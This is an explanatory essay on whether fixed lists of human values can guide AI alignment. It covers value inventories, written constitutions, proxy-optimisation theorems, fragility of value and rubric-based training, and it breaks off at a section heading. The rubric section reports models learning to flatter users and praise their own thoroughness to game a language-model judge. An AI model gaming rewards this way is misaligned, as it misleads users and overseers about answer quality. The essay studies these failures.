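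To find the positions, Peterson asked more than 200 academic philosophers and several hundred engineering students how similar the cases were, and used multidimensional scaling to turn their answers into maps. He reported that the cases generally fell where his account predicted. Critics objected that the question was too vague, because two cases can be alike in one respect and different in another. In *Can We Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (2021), Steven Verheyen and Peterson surveyed engineering ethics students about new cases and concluded that moral principles can be represented as regions of a shared space. Peterson and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors have since proposed measuring an AI system's alignment by comparing its map with people's.

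These surveys are evidence that people's judgments of moral similarity have some common structure. They also show that the number of categories and the number of dimensions are separate questions, since five principles can be five regions on a two-dimensional map with unnamed axes. But they are weak evidence that five principles are enough. Peterson chose the cases with his principles in mind, so a sixth principle had little chance to appear. Respondents were also asked specifically about moral similarity. They had to know that consent matters before they could place surgery with consent far from surgery without it, so the map records their existing moral judgment.

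### Inventories without a fixed list

If nobody can name all the categories in advance, researchers can collect values case by case, as Sorensen and colleagues did for ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*. They took its 31,000 situations from what people typed into Delphi, a public demo of a model that gave moral verdicts. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, with a reason for each one. Human reviewers rated 91% of the roughly 218,000 resulting entries as high quality.

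The team used these entries to train Kaleido, a model that takes any value, written as a phrase, and any situation, and estimates whether the value is relevant and whether it counts for or against the action. A user could therefore ask about a value that no fixed list includes, such as "keeping a promise to the dead". Sorensen (2025) reports in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that the model's judgments change with the details of a situation and help explain why people disagree.

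The entries are grouped only loosely, as values, rights or duties. This hides overlaps, such as when a nurse who tells the truth satisfies both "honesty" as a value and "the duty to tell the truth", which count as separate entries. The grouping can also hide differences, since "respect" for a dying man's wishes and "respect" for a head of department have the same name but call for quite different behaviour. Reviewers can also confirm that a listed value is relevant more easily than they can think of one that GPT-4 left out.

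Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, found 3,307 values in real conversations with Claude. The team took about 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept roughly 308,000 in which the answers involved more than stating facts. A Claude model named the values that these answers expressed. The team then grouped similar names into clusters, and grouped those clusters again, to arrive at five headings. Practical values made up about 31% of occurrences, epistemic values (such as accuracy) 22%, social values 21%, protective values 14% and personal values 11%.

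Those percentages measure how often a value came up, not how much it matters. Preventing harm may be relevant to very few requests, compared with thousands for professionalism, but in those few it can matter more than everything else. Grouping values under five headings also removes the context in which Claude expressed them. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events, so an average over all conversations describes neither kind of answer well.

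A summary under five headings also hides rare values. The full inventory contained small clusters such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic thought probably came from jailbreaks, in which users get around the model's training. An auditor would want to see those clusters first. Another weakness is that a model from the same family as the one under study assigned the labels, and it may share that model's blind spots.

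An open inventory like this isn't necessarily complete. The count of 3,307 depends on the week, the users, the product and how finely the model distinguished between names. Another week of conversations would probably add more.

### When the values change

A list of values can also become outdated. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, describes several kinds of value change in *Design for value change*. A new value can emerge, an existing one can become relevant to a technology or gain priority, and people can reinterpret a value or translate it into different requirements. Sustainability is now a standard concern for engineers, but a list of engineering values from 1950 is unlikely to have included it.

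A change in what a value's name means is harder to notice than a new value missing from an old list. People who worried about privacy in 1970 might have thought of a stranger reading their letters, while people today may think of a company inferring an illness from their purchases. If both groups rate privacy at 5 out of 6, the scores match but may not measure the same thing. Measurement invariance addresses the same problem between countries, but here the groups are separated by time.

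Technology can cause such changes. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied what people wrote online about Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, and found that the device led people to rethink what privacy means in public places. The designers could not have learned the public's full view of privacy beforehand, because part of it formed in response to the product.

Designers have argued about fixed lists of values for years. In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and others began developing value-sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning listed 13 values that often matter in computer systems, including privacy, trust, informed consent, courtesy and calmness. Friedman and her colleagues held that some values are universal, although people in different cultures express them differently.

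Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that designers who begin with such a list tend to find the values that are on it. They recommended first studying what the people affected care about. In 2012, Borning himself, writing with Michael Muller, called for more modest claims about universal values and more attention to whose voice a design study represents.

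Both sides have a point, because they guard against different mistakes. A team that interviews hospital patients may never hear about informed consent, since few people mention a protection they take for granted, and a list reminds the team to ask. But if the patients care most about not dying alone, a team that asks only about the 13 values may never find out. Using the list as a check after the interviews reduces both problems.

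### Values written as sentences

Because a language model can read instructions, developers can describe values in sentences instead of reducing them to scores. But when Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. They warn that this can reduce complex ideas to choices between two options.

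Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that single words such as "freedom" give a model too little guidance. They define values as criteria that people use when choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When you choose a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, you want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy reflects something you value.

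In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should answer a particular question and writes each person's criteria on a "values card". One question came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Someone who favours "authority" or "tradition" might get a card about helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, while someone who favours "freedom" might get one about encouraging her to make her own choice, without imposing any other agenda. The same answer could satisfy both cards, even though the words "authority" and "freedom" clash.

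Participants then see pairs of cards and say which is wiser for that context. Each judgment adds an arrow from one card to the wiser one, forming what the team calls a moral graph. The graph does not rank values overall, because a card can be wiser in one context and not in another. When a representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three divisive questions, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Cards based on relevant experience were often judged among the wisest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion.

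These results are about how people felt about the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial doesn't show that such a model would behave better. The trial also used only three questions, too few to show how well the cards apply to new questions. And because the chatbot helped write the cards, participants' approval may partly reflect its skill with words.

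A value profile describes a person rather than a question. A language model reads some of the person's past judgments, such as which chatbot answers they found offensive, and writes a short text about the values that could explain them. A second model predicts the person's other judgments from this text alone. Sorensen found that the profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the past judgments. If those judgments gave the second model 1 bit of information about the person's next one, the profile would give it over 0.7 bits.

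This is a good result for a text that the person can read and correct, but it is a share of what the examples revealed, not of everything the person values. If someone's past judgments were all about rude language, even a perfect profile would not include their views on lying to the dying. Sorensen also used the profiles to sort people into a fixed number of groups, which predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. So a few categories can help predict judgments if they come from people's past judgments instead of their age or sex.

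AI companies have written much longer descriptions of how their models should behave. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares possible answers according to written principles, and developers use its choices for training. Klingefjord and colleagues criticised the short constitutions of the time as vague. Several principles might apply to the same answer, with no rule for which took priority. One constitution written with public input included the principle that the AI should "always do the right thing", which is hard to disagree with but gives a nurse no practical guidance.

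Later documents address part of this criticism. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is tens of pages long, explains the reasons for its guidance and generally relies on good judgment more than strict rules. It sets out which broad concerns should usually take priority and lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks instructions by who gave them, so that a user can't override the company's most basic rules. Sample conversations show how its principles apply.

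McDowell would probably recognise the constitution's format. He wrote that any attempt to put a moral outlook into words will look like the teaching that instils it, with approximate generalisations and examples that rely on the reader to understand "and so on". Such a text works on a model only to the extent that the model has learned to continue the examples as people would. A long text therefore depends on its reader, as the word "benevolence" does, though it gives the reader much more guidance. It is also harder to audit. If a chatbot tells a daughter a comforting lie, both the company and its critics may find support in the constitution.

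### The case for keeping the list fixed

The uncodifiability argument is about whether a list could settle every case, but most lists are meant to do less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why an action is right from principles that help people act well. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is good advice that explains much less. Likewise, a list of ten value categories can be a good checklist for someone reviewing a thousand answers even if it poorly explains what makes an answer right.

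The philosopher W. D. Ross took a similar position in 1930. He listed several basic duties, such as gratitude, and held that each always counts for something, but he didn't think exceptionless principles could settle conflicts between them. A committee can follow his example by fixing the categories and leaving the verdict to people. Some particularists would reject even this. David McNaughton called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", but he had in mind a sensitive person who sees each situation clearly. A hospital also has to plan for tired nurses and unreliable software.

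Fixing the categories in advance also makes it harder for a company to avoid blame. A company that can name the relevant values after each incident can describe a lie to a daughter as "emotional support" and never mention honesty. If it has promised to report an honesty score for every answer, it has to publish the low score or explain why it doesn't. It could still influence the score through its choice of encoder, but outsiders can run another encoder on the same answers and compare the results. With an open inventory, two auditors may use different names for values, and they must first agree whether "candour" and "transparency" are the same value before they can compare their findings.

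Comparison over time also needs a stable list. If the hospital rewrites its categories every year, it can't tell whether its chatbot has become less honest or whether "honesty" now covers more. One solution is to keep a core set of categories fixed and separately record every complaint that fits no category. The list is probably good enough for its purpose if 20 of 1,000 complaints don't fit. But if 200 don't fit, and most of those are about patients who died alone, the committee knows which category to add.

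A fixed list of values leaves less room for interpretation than a prose description, though how much less depends on the categories. "Was the answer benevolent?" is nearly as open to interpretation as a paragraph of prose, while "Did the answer state something false?" is much less so. Narrow questions are therefore the easiest to enforce, but they are also the most likely to miss something. A person who reviews the answers can still notice what the questions miss, but a system trained to raise the listed scores isn't rewarded for protecting a value that isn't listed.

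## What goes wrong when a system optimises an incomplete list?

A chatbot trained to raise ten listed scores might leave an unlisted value, such as patients not dying alone, unchanged. It can also damage that value, because the resources it uses to raise the scores are no longer available for other things. How severe the damage is depends mostly on how the values compete with one another and how strongly the system optimises the scores.

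### Fragility and complexity

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable copy of human values will contain almost nothing of worth. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would cause this, though he doesn't think every omission would. For example, a mind that had nearly all human values but never got bored of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might care about the feeling of discovery or friendship but not about whether anything had been discovered or anyone befriended.

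Fragility differs from the complexity-of-value thesis, which is only about how long the full description of human values is. A phone number is short but fragile, since a call with one wrong digit won't reach the right person. A digital photograph takes millions of numbers, yet hardly anyone notices if a few hundred of them are wrong. Human values could therefore be very complex and a rough summary of them could still be good enough, so anyone who argues that a short list is dangerous has to argue for fragility as well.

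Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* calls it a "fool's errand" to list the most important human qualities, then names sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. So even he allows that a few dimensions may capture much of what matters, provided each includes its full content and not just its name.

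### Four attributes and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the worry mathematically. People care about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each one. They give a machine a simplified objective, the proxy, that rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. More of any attribute takes more resources, and a state of the world is possible only if the resources it needs stay within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

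Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The company includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

The following numbers illustrate this example and do not come from the paper. They assume that no attribute can fall below zero. If all four attributes start at 5, their squares add up to exactly 100 and the total is 20. A system that maximises revenue and engagement equally raises each to about 7.07 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

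That starting point favours the case against proxies, because its total of 20 is the highest the budget allows and any change would lower it. Suppose instead that the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
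| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide to true value for more than half of the optimisation, and a company that checked its results at that point would be pleased. Most of the harm comes at the end. Raising the proxy from 14 to 14.1 lowers true value by almost two points, because giving up the last of the diversity and well-being adds hardly any revenue or engagement.

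### Why the omitted attributes hit the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to every continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes and omits at least one attribute. If the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

As long as well-being is above its floor, the machine can lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed budget to increase revenue, which raises the proxy. The machine therefore can't have settled at the highest possible proxy score until well-being reaches its floor.

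This reasoning assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources. A chatbot with ten minutes for each family has to divide that time between explaining the illness and listening, so the model fits well if the hospital scores only explanations. But telling the truth often takes no longer than lying, so a proxy that omits honesty won't necessarily reduce it to the minimum. Honesty is at risk when a lie would raise one of the listed scores, such as reported comfort.

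An attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster, so Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it becomes one. Pick any level of utility *u* and consider all the states that are affordable and have at least that utility:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

where *C*(*s*) is the cost of state *s* minus the budget. The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*. In this setting, a compact set is one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than *u*. By the theorem, this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility down to any level *u*, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

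In the proof, compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility of at least *u* has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute slightly to raise a listed one, if the floor permits. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*. A machine that keeps raising the proxy will therefore eventually reach states with utility below *u* and stay there. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this set of states isn't compact, there is a proxy that the machine can maximise while utility keeps returning to *u* or higher.

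Because of the condition about floors, the theorem is alarming only for values that can get far worse than they are now. In the feed with a floor of zero, the true total ends at 14.1 rather than at minus a million. The rule about squares wouldn't suit negative levels anyway, since squares grow again below zero.

### A condition that is easier to check

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, which can't fall below zero. A state is possible only if 2 to the power of its happiness plus 2 to the power of its beauty is at most 20. True utility is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If both began at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both began at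 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The example meets the compactness condition in both cases, so the condition doesn't determine whether using the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level. Proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, but a committee can discuss it. The hospital can ask whether any gain on its ten scores would make up for a complete loss of honesty. If none would, and honesty is an unscored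 attribute that competes with a scored one, the committee shouldn't let a system maximise those scores without limit.

These results all concern where optimisation ends up. Neth points out that they don't show how quickly things go wrong, and that a proxy may do a lot of good in the meantime.

### Mentioning every value, but crudely

A hospital might respond by completing its list. Neth notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would then no longer cover it, because a simple proxy can also respond crudely to every attribute. For example, someone who doesn't know how much two attributes matter might add them with equal weights.

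In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies of this kind, which they call tradeoff proxies. They model human value as a continuous function that rises with each of a finite number of attributes. The proxy is also continuous and rises with each of the same attributes, but it may trade them off at different rates. They assume that the range of possible attribute levels is bounded.

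Cross and colleagues' result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. A proxy is catastrophic to level *η* if expected human value ends up at or below *η* as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. They prove that such a tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a human value of *η* or less.

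The "only if" part holds because maximising a proxy that rises with every attribute always leads to the frontier. For the other part, take the frontier state that people like least. No possible state is at least as good on every attribute and better on one, so one can draw a curved surface that touches the set of possible states only at that point. One can then build a proxy that gives every point on the surface the same value and every possible state below it a lower value. A system that maximises this proxy ends up in that least-liked state.

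In the feed example, the worst frontier state has one attribute at 10 and the others at zero, for a total of 10. So a proxy that includes all four attributes can do more damage than the one that omitted two and ended at 14.1. But it would have to be badly wrong. If the proxy is a weighted sum that counts revenue twice as much as each of the others, the system ends at a total of about 18.9, barely below the best possible 20. If revenue counts ten times as much, the total is about 12.8. (These figures are again illustrative arithmetic.)

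Small errors have mild effects only for some shapes of budget. Suppose the chatbot can split ten minutes between explaining and listening, and each minute of either earns a constant number of points. If explaining has a weight of 1.1 and listening has a weight of 1, the highest score comes from spending all ten minutes explaining, even if the family wants some of both. A scoring curve that gives fewer points for each additional minute would prevent this, which is one reason to prefer the general additive model to fixed weights.

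Cross and colleagues also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if there is a state that is neither better nor worse than any other on every attribute. They consider such a state possible but not very natural. A complete list therefore offers some protection, because it keeps the system from wasting what people value, but the system can still balance those things badly.

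### One wrong answer among many

Instead of comparing attributes, a developer might test how often the system's values match people's. Cross and colleagues show how little this can guarantee, using the example of an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because they would crash. The system's values match people's for the first three states, but it gives the crash a value of 1, the highest of the four.

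It agrees with people in three cases out of four, but it will choose the crash every time. It would pass a test that tolerates disagreement in a quarter of the states. If there are finitely many states and people regard none as perfect, only a test that permits no disagreement can exclude every catastrophic proxy. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, so even a system that agrees with people in 99.9% of them could have one fatal preference. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds, where a proxy can match human values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst point.

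If people do regard some states as perfect, a looser test is enough, since a catastrophic proxy must then get all of those states wrong too. The theorem is also about tests that count disagreements without regard to which ones matter. A railway engineer wouldn't sample switch settings at random, because she knows to fear a crash and would check the settings that could cause one first.

These results also show only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spike in their proof isn't particularly natural and that they don't know how likely training is to produce anything like it.

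### Doubts about how far fragility reaches

Critics of the fragility claim have concentrated on that question of likelihood. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, noticed that in the usual examples, something is missing entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. A person describing a face from memory might forget the nostrils. A model that has learned from many pictures of faces also makes errors, but it rarely produces a face without nostrils. She expects the errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

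Her comparison is less reassuring for hand-defined dimensions, because a short list written by a committee is especially likely to omit an entire value. A learned model is also vulnerable, because a system that maximises the model's output will search for inputs on which the model is wrong.

Grace also questions the assumption that an AI system would take control suddenly and keep its initial values permanently. Companies, governments and individuals already pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure partly correct them. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they can do it faster than the systems gain influence. A proof about unlimited optimisation doesn't settle that empirical question.

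In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to reconstruct the argument that fragility holds in general. The argument is that two value systems may agree on familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where they may diverge. If they do, the option that scores highest on the slightly wrong values is no better by the right ones than an option picked at random. He borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the map.

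Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight. Someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, and by how much. He also notes that the argument, as stated, applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness in a simulation, outcomes that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, most people's ideal worlds would be worthless to most other people. Optimists can reply that people would agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith considers that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

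He thinks that many people, given such power, would create a fairly good world by others' standards. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under strong optimisation, and the general fragility claim is too strong. The narrower claim still holds, because a system that gives no weight to something people need has no reason to preserve it.

### Training on rubrics

Developers now train language models on rubrics, which are very close to hand-written lists. A rubric is a set of criteria for judging answers to a particular question, and each criterion is worth a number of points. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

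For the daughter's question, a rubric might give 5 points for describing her father's condition accurately, 4 for suggesting that she come soon and 3 for acknowledging her fear. It might subtract 8 for false reassurance. An answer that is accurate and suggests coming soon but ignores her fear scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rubric scoring resembles the attribute-scoring reward models, except that the criteria can change with every question.

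*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) reports that models trained with rubrics scored up to roughly 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. A language model wrote most of the training rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so the gain is partly evidence that training on criteria helps a model meet criteria. An answer to the daughter's question could earn all 12 points with one stock sentence per criterion and still sound like a form letter.

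Zenan Huang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), found that scores stopped reflecting the quality of answers during training. Their models learned to open answers with praise for the user's question, or to add remarks on how thorough the answer was, because the judge rewarded this. The team examined answers with suspiciously high scores and wrote another rubric to penalise these tricks in later training. They could then train for longer without the same collapse, but could only penalise tricks they had already seen.

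An earlier experiment measured the same pattern more exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. When they picked the best of many answers, the gain in true quality closely followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

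where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and the whole gain has disappeared at *d* = *α*/*β*, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The shape resembles the true total in the feed example, although here the proxy was a learned imitation and not a list with missing items.

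In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Junkai Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in judging the best answers matter most. A rubric that reliably separates bad answers from good ones is useful at first. But once nearly all the answers are good, training depends on differences between good and excellent ones, and a rubric that doesn't capture these will reward something irrelevant. They therefore wrote new criteria by comparing pairs of strong and varied answers and asking what made one better. In their experiments, rubrics refined this way substantially reduced over-optimisation.

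### Updating the list

Revising a rubric during training is a practical version of a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove works in their model. They measure an attribute's importance at a given moment by its sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. At each step, people choose a proxy that contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all other attributes constant. If utility has no increasing returns and costs rise smoothly, this process leads to the best possible state.

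In the feed that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the scarce attributes have the highest sensitivity. The company could first let the system trade revenue against diversity. With the other two attributes fixed, the best balance is 5 each, which raises the total from 16 to 18. The system could then trade engagement against well-being until these also reach 5 each, raising the total to 20. Each proxy would include only two attributes, like the one that failed, but the system would stop at the best balance and leave the other two attributes unchanged.

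Neth objects that a company that can measure every attribute and its importance hardly needs a proxy. He prefers a weaker version he calls "chill optimization", which means using the best proxy available, stopping if things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but even that can be hard to get because harm may come late or have other causes.

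In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) automated part of the process. During training, a language model compares answers from the current version of the system with answers from a reference version, and adds criteria for differences the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The same approach could draw on the hospital's record of complaints that fit no category, so that new criteria come from people instead of a model.

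### Limiting optimisation and staying uncertain

A developer who can't improve the list can still limit how far the system optimises it. In the feed example, stopping when revenue and engagement reach 5 captures all the benefit. Holding the omitted attributes constant also prevents the loss, but it prevents any gain from the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), where the whole budget is already in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant would be difficult in practice.

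Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer takes a collection of ordinary options, such as actual nurses' answers, and picks at random from, for example, the top-scoring 1% instead of always choosing the highest-scoring option. No option can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original collection. If nurses tell a seriously harmful lie once in 100,000 answers, the chatbot will do so at most once in 1,000. Whether that is rare enough depends on how many families the chatbot talks to, and the guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary answers.

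A system can also treat its objective as incomplete evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their simulation, a designer specified how desirable different kinds of ground were but hadn't thought of lava. A robot that took the specification literally would cross lava when it appeared, while a robot that allowed for the designer having overlooked lava would go around it. A hospital chatbot built on this principle would hand over to a nurse when a conversation was unlike anything the committee had in mind, though some of these interruptions would be unnecessary.

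Developers can approximate such uncertainty by scoring each answer with several reward models and accepting it only if even the lowest score is high. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced over-optimisation in experiments similar to those of Gao and colleagues. The method works when the models make different mistakes. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss an important attribute. If five rubrics all omit dying alone, for example, none of their scores will reflect it, and the chatbot will be no more cautious about it.

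## Are human preferences low-dimensional when the dimensions are learned?

A committee that doubts its own list of values can learn the dimensions from data instead. It would collect many choices between pairs of chatbot answers and have a program find the dimensions that best explain them. Researchers can then measure how many dimensions are enough. Some people expect the number to be small because they don't see how a machine could learn human values otherwise.

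### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* holds that evolution shaped narrow channels for motivation, which allow a tiny genetic change to alter one part of behaviour. If everything people want passes through those channels, an observer has few unknowns to work out. The post also suggests that the inconsistency of people's values, which many researchers take as bad news for alignment, is what we should expect when something complicated loses detail in compression.

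The post's numbers come from a theorem about learning by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every state of the world has *k* known features. For a driver, these might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. It watches *m* runs of the expert's behaviour, then looks for a way of acting that produces the same feature totals on average. The learner will probably do almost as well as the expert if

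*m* ≥ 2*k* / (*ε*(1 − *γ*))² × ln(2*k*/*δ*)

where *ε* is the acceptable shortfall in total reward and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. The discount factor *γ* determines how far ahead rewards count, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

The post sets *ε* to 0.1 and *δ* to 0.05. With *γ* at 0.99, ten features require about 120 million runs, and 1,000 features require about 21 billion, 177 times as many. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if values really have 1,000 dimensions.

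The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support that conclusion. In the theorem, *ε* is an amount of total reward, which can reach 100 with these settings, so *ε* = 0.1 is a 0.1% tolerance, not the 10% the post describes. A 10% tolerance means *ε* = 10, which cuts both requirements by a factor of 10,000. The theorem also gives a number of runs that is enough, which may be far more than a learner needs.

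*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, a later paper by Syed and Schapire, removes most of the gap between ten and 1,000 features. It proves a bound on the number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of *k*. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in total reward can't be larger than the worst error on any single feature. This means the learner only has to estimate each feature well separately. Abbeel and Ng instead limit the combined error across all the features, so every additional feature forces the learner to estimate the others more precisely. Under the newer bound, more features still require a few more runs, because there are more chances for one estimate to be badly off. Syed and Schapire believe that this improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm.

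| Bound | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 bound, *ε* = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| 2004 bound, *ε* = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Later bound, *ε* = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

(The last row assumes that the later algorithm has no other sources of error.)

Both theorems also assume that the learner can already recognise the features, such as "collision" and "middle lane". They bound only the number of examples needed to learn the features' weights. A machine watching nurses would first have to learn to recognise false reassurance, and neither bound counts the examples required for that.

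One commenter on the post objected to the inference that human values are simple because of how they evolved. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are fairly simple, what a person comes to value also depends on a lifetime of complicated experience, so a short reward function doesn't usefully limit how long a description of those values would be. The commenter added that any effective learning algorithm favours simple solutions anyway, so the genetic bottleneck may explain nothing. On this view, human values aren't especially simple, but they are small enough to leave room in the brain for other things.

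If complex values would be hopeless to learn, that is a reason to hope that values are simple, but it isn't evidence that they are. People do learn one another's values from fairly few examples, but that could be because they have similar brains and upbringings rather than because values have few dimensions.

The post proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. But they could also level off because the encoder had discarded the relevant details or because the person chose inconsistently.

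### Principal components as judges

The post's evidence comes partly from a method called Decomposed Reward Models. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 550,000 pairs of answers in which one had been preferred to the other. They used a language model to turn each answer, together with its question, into an embedding, then subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. For example, if the chosen answer's embedding is (3, 1) and the rejected one's is (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1).

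Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can act as a judge that scores a pair by the difference's coordinate along that direction, with a positive score favouring the chosen answer. For the difference (2, −1), the first judge gives a score of 2, which is correct, and the second gives −1, which is wrong. Gemma-2B, the smaller of the team's two main models, has embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so it yields 2,048 judges.

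The first component alone did about as well as a scorer trained on the same pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, it was right 73.5% of the time with Gemma-2B, against 73.3% for the trained scorer. With the larger Llama3-8B, the component was right 86.9% of the time and the trained scorer 86.2%. On a second benchmark, which covers more specific preferences such as humour, the component did slightly better than the trained scorer with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one.

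This is surprising because the method barely uses the information about which answer won. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair would change the difference from (2, −1) to (−2, 1), which lies on the same line through the origin. The labels affect the components only through the average difference, and Luo and colleagues assume that the data have been centred to make this zero. The analysis can't determine which end of each component people like, so they have to consider both. The components therefore describe how answers differ, and the link with preferences has to come largely from the embeddings. Both models had already been trained as reward models, which probably arranged good and bad answers along a common direction.

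Some of the labels on the pairs came from a GPT model, so a component that predicts the labels may partly reflect that model's outputs rather than human preferences.

### Were the gains luck?

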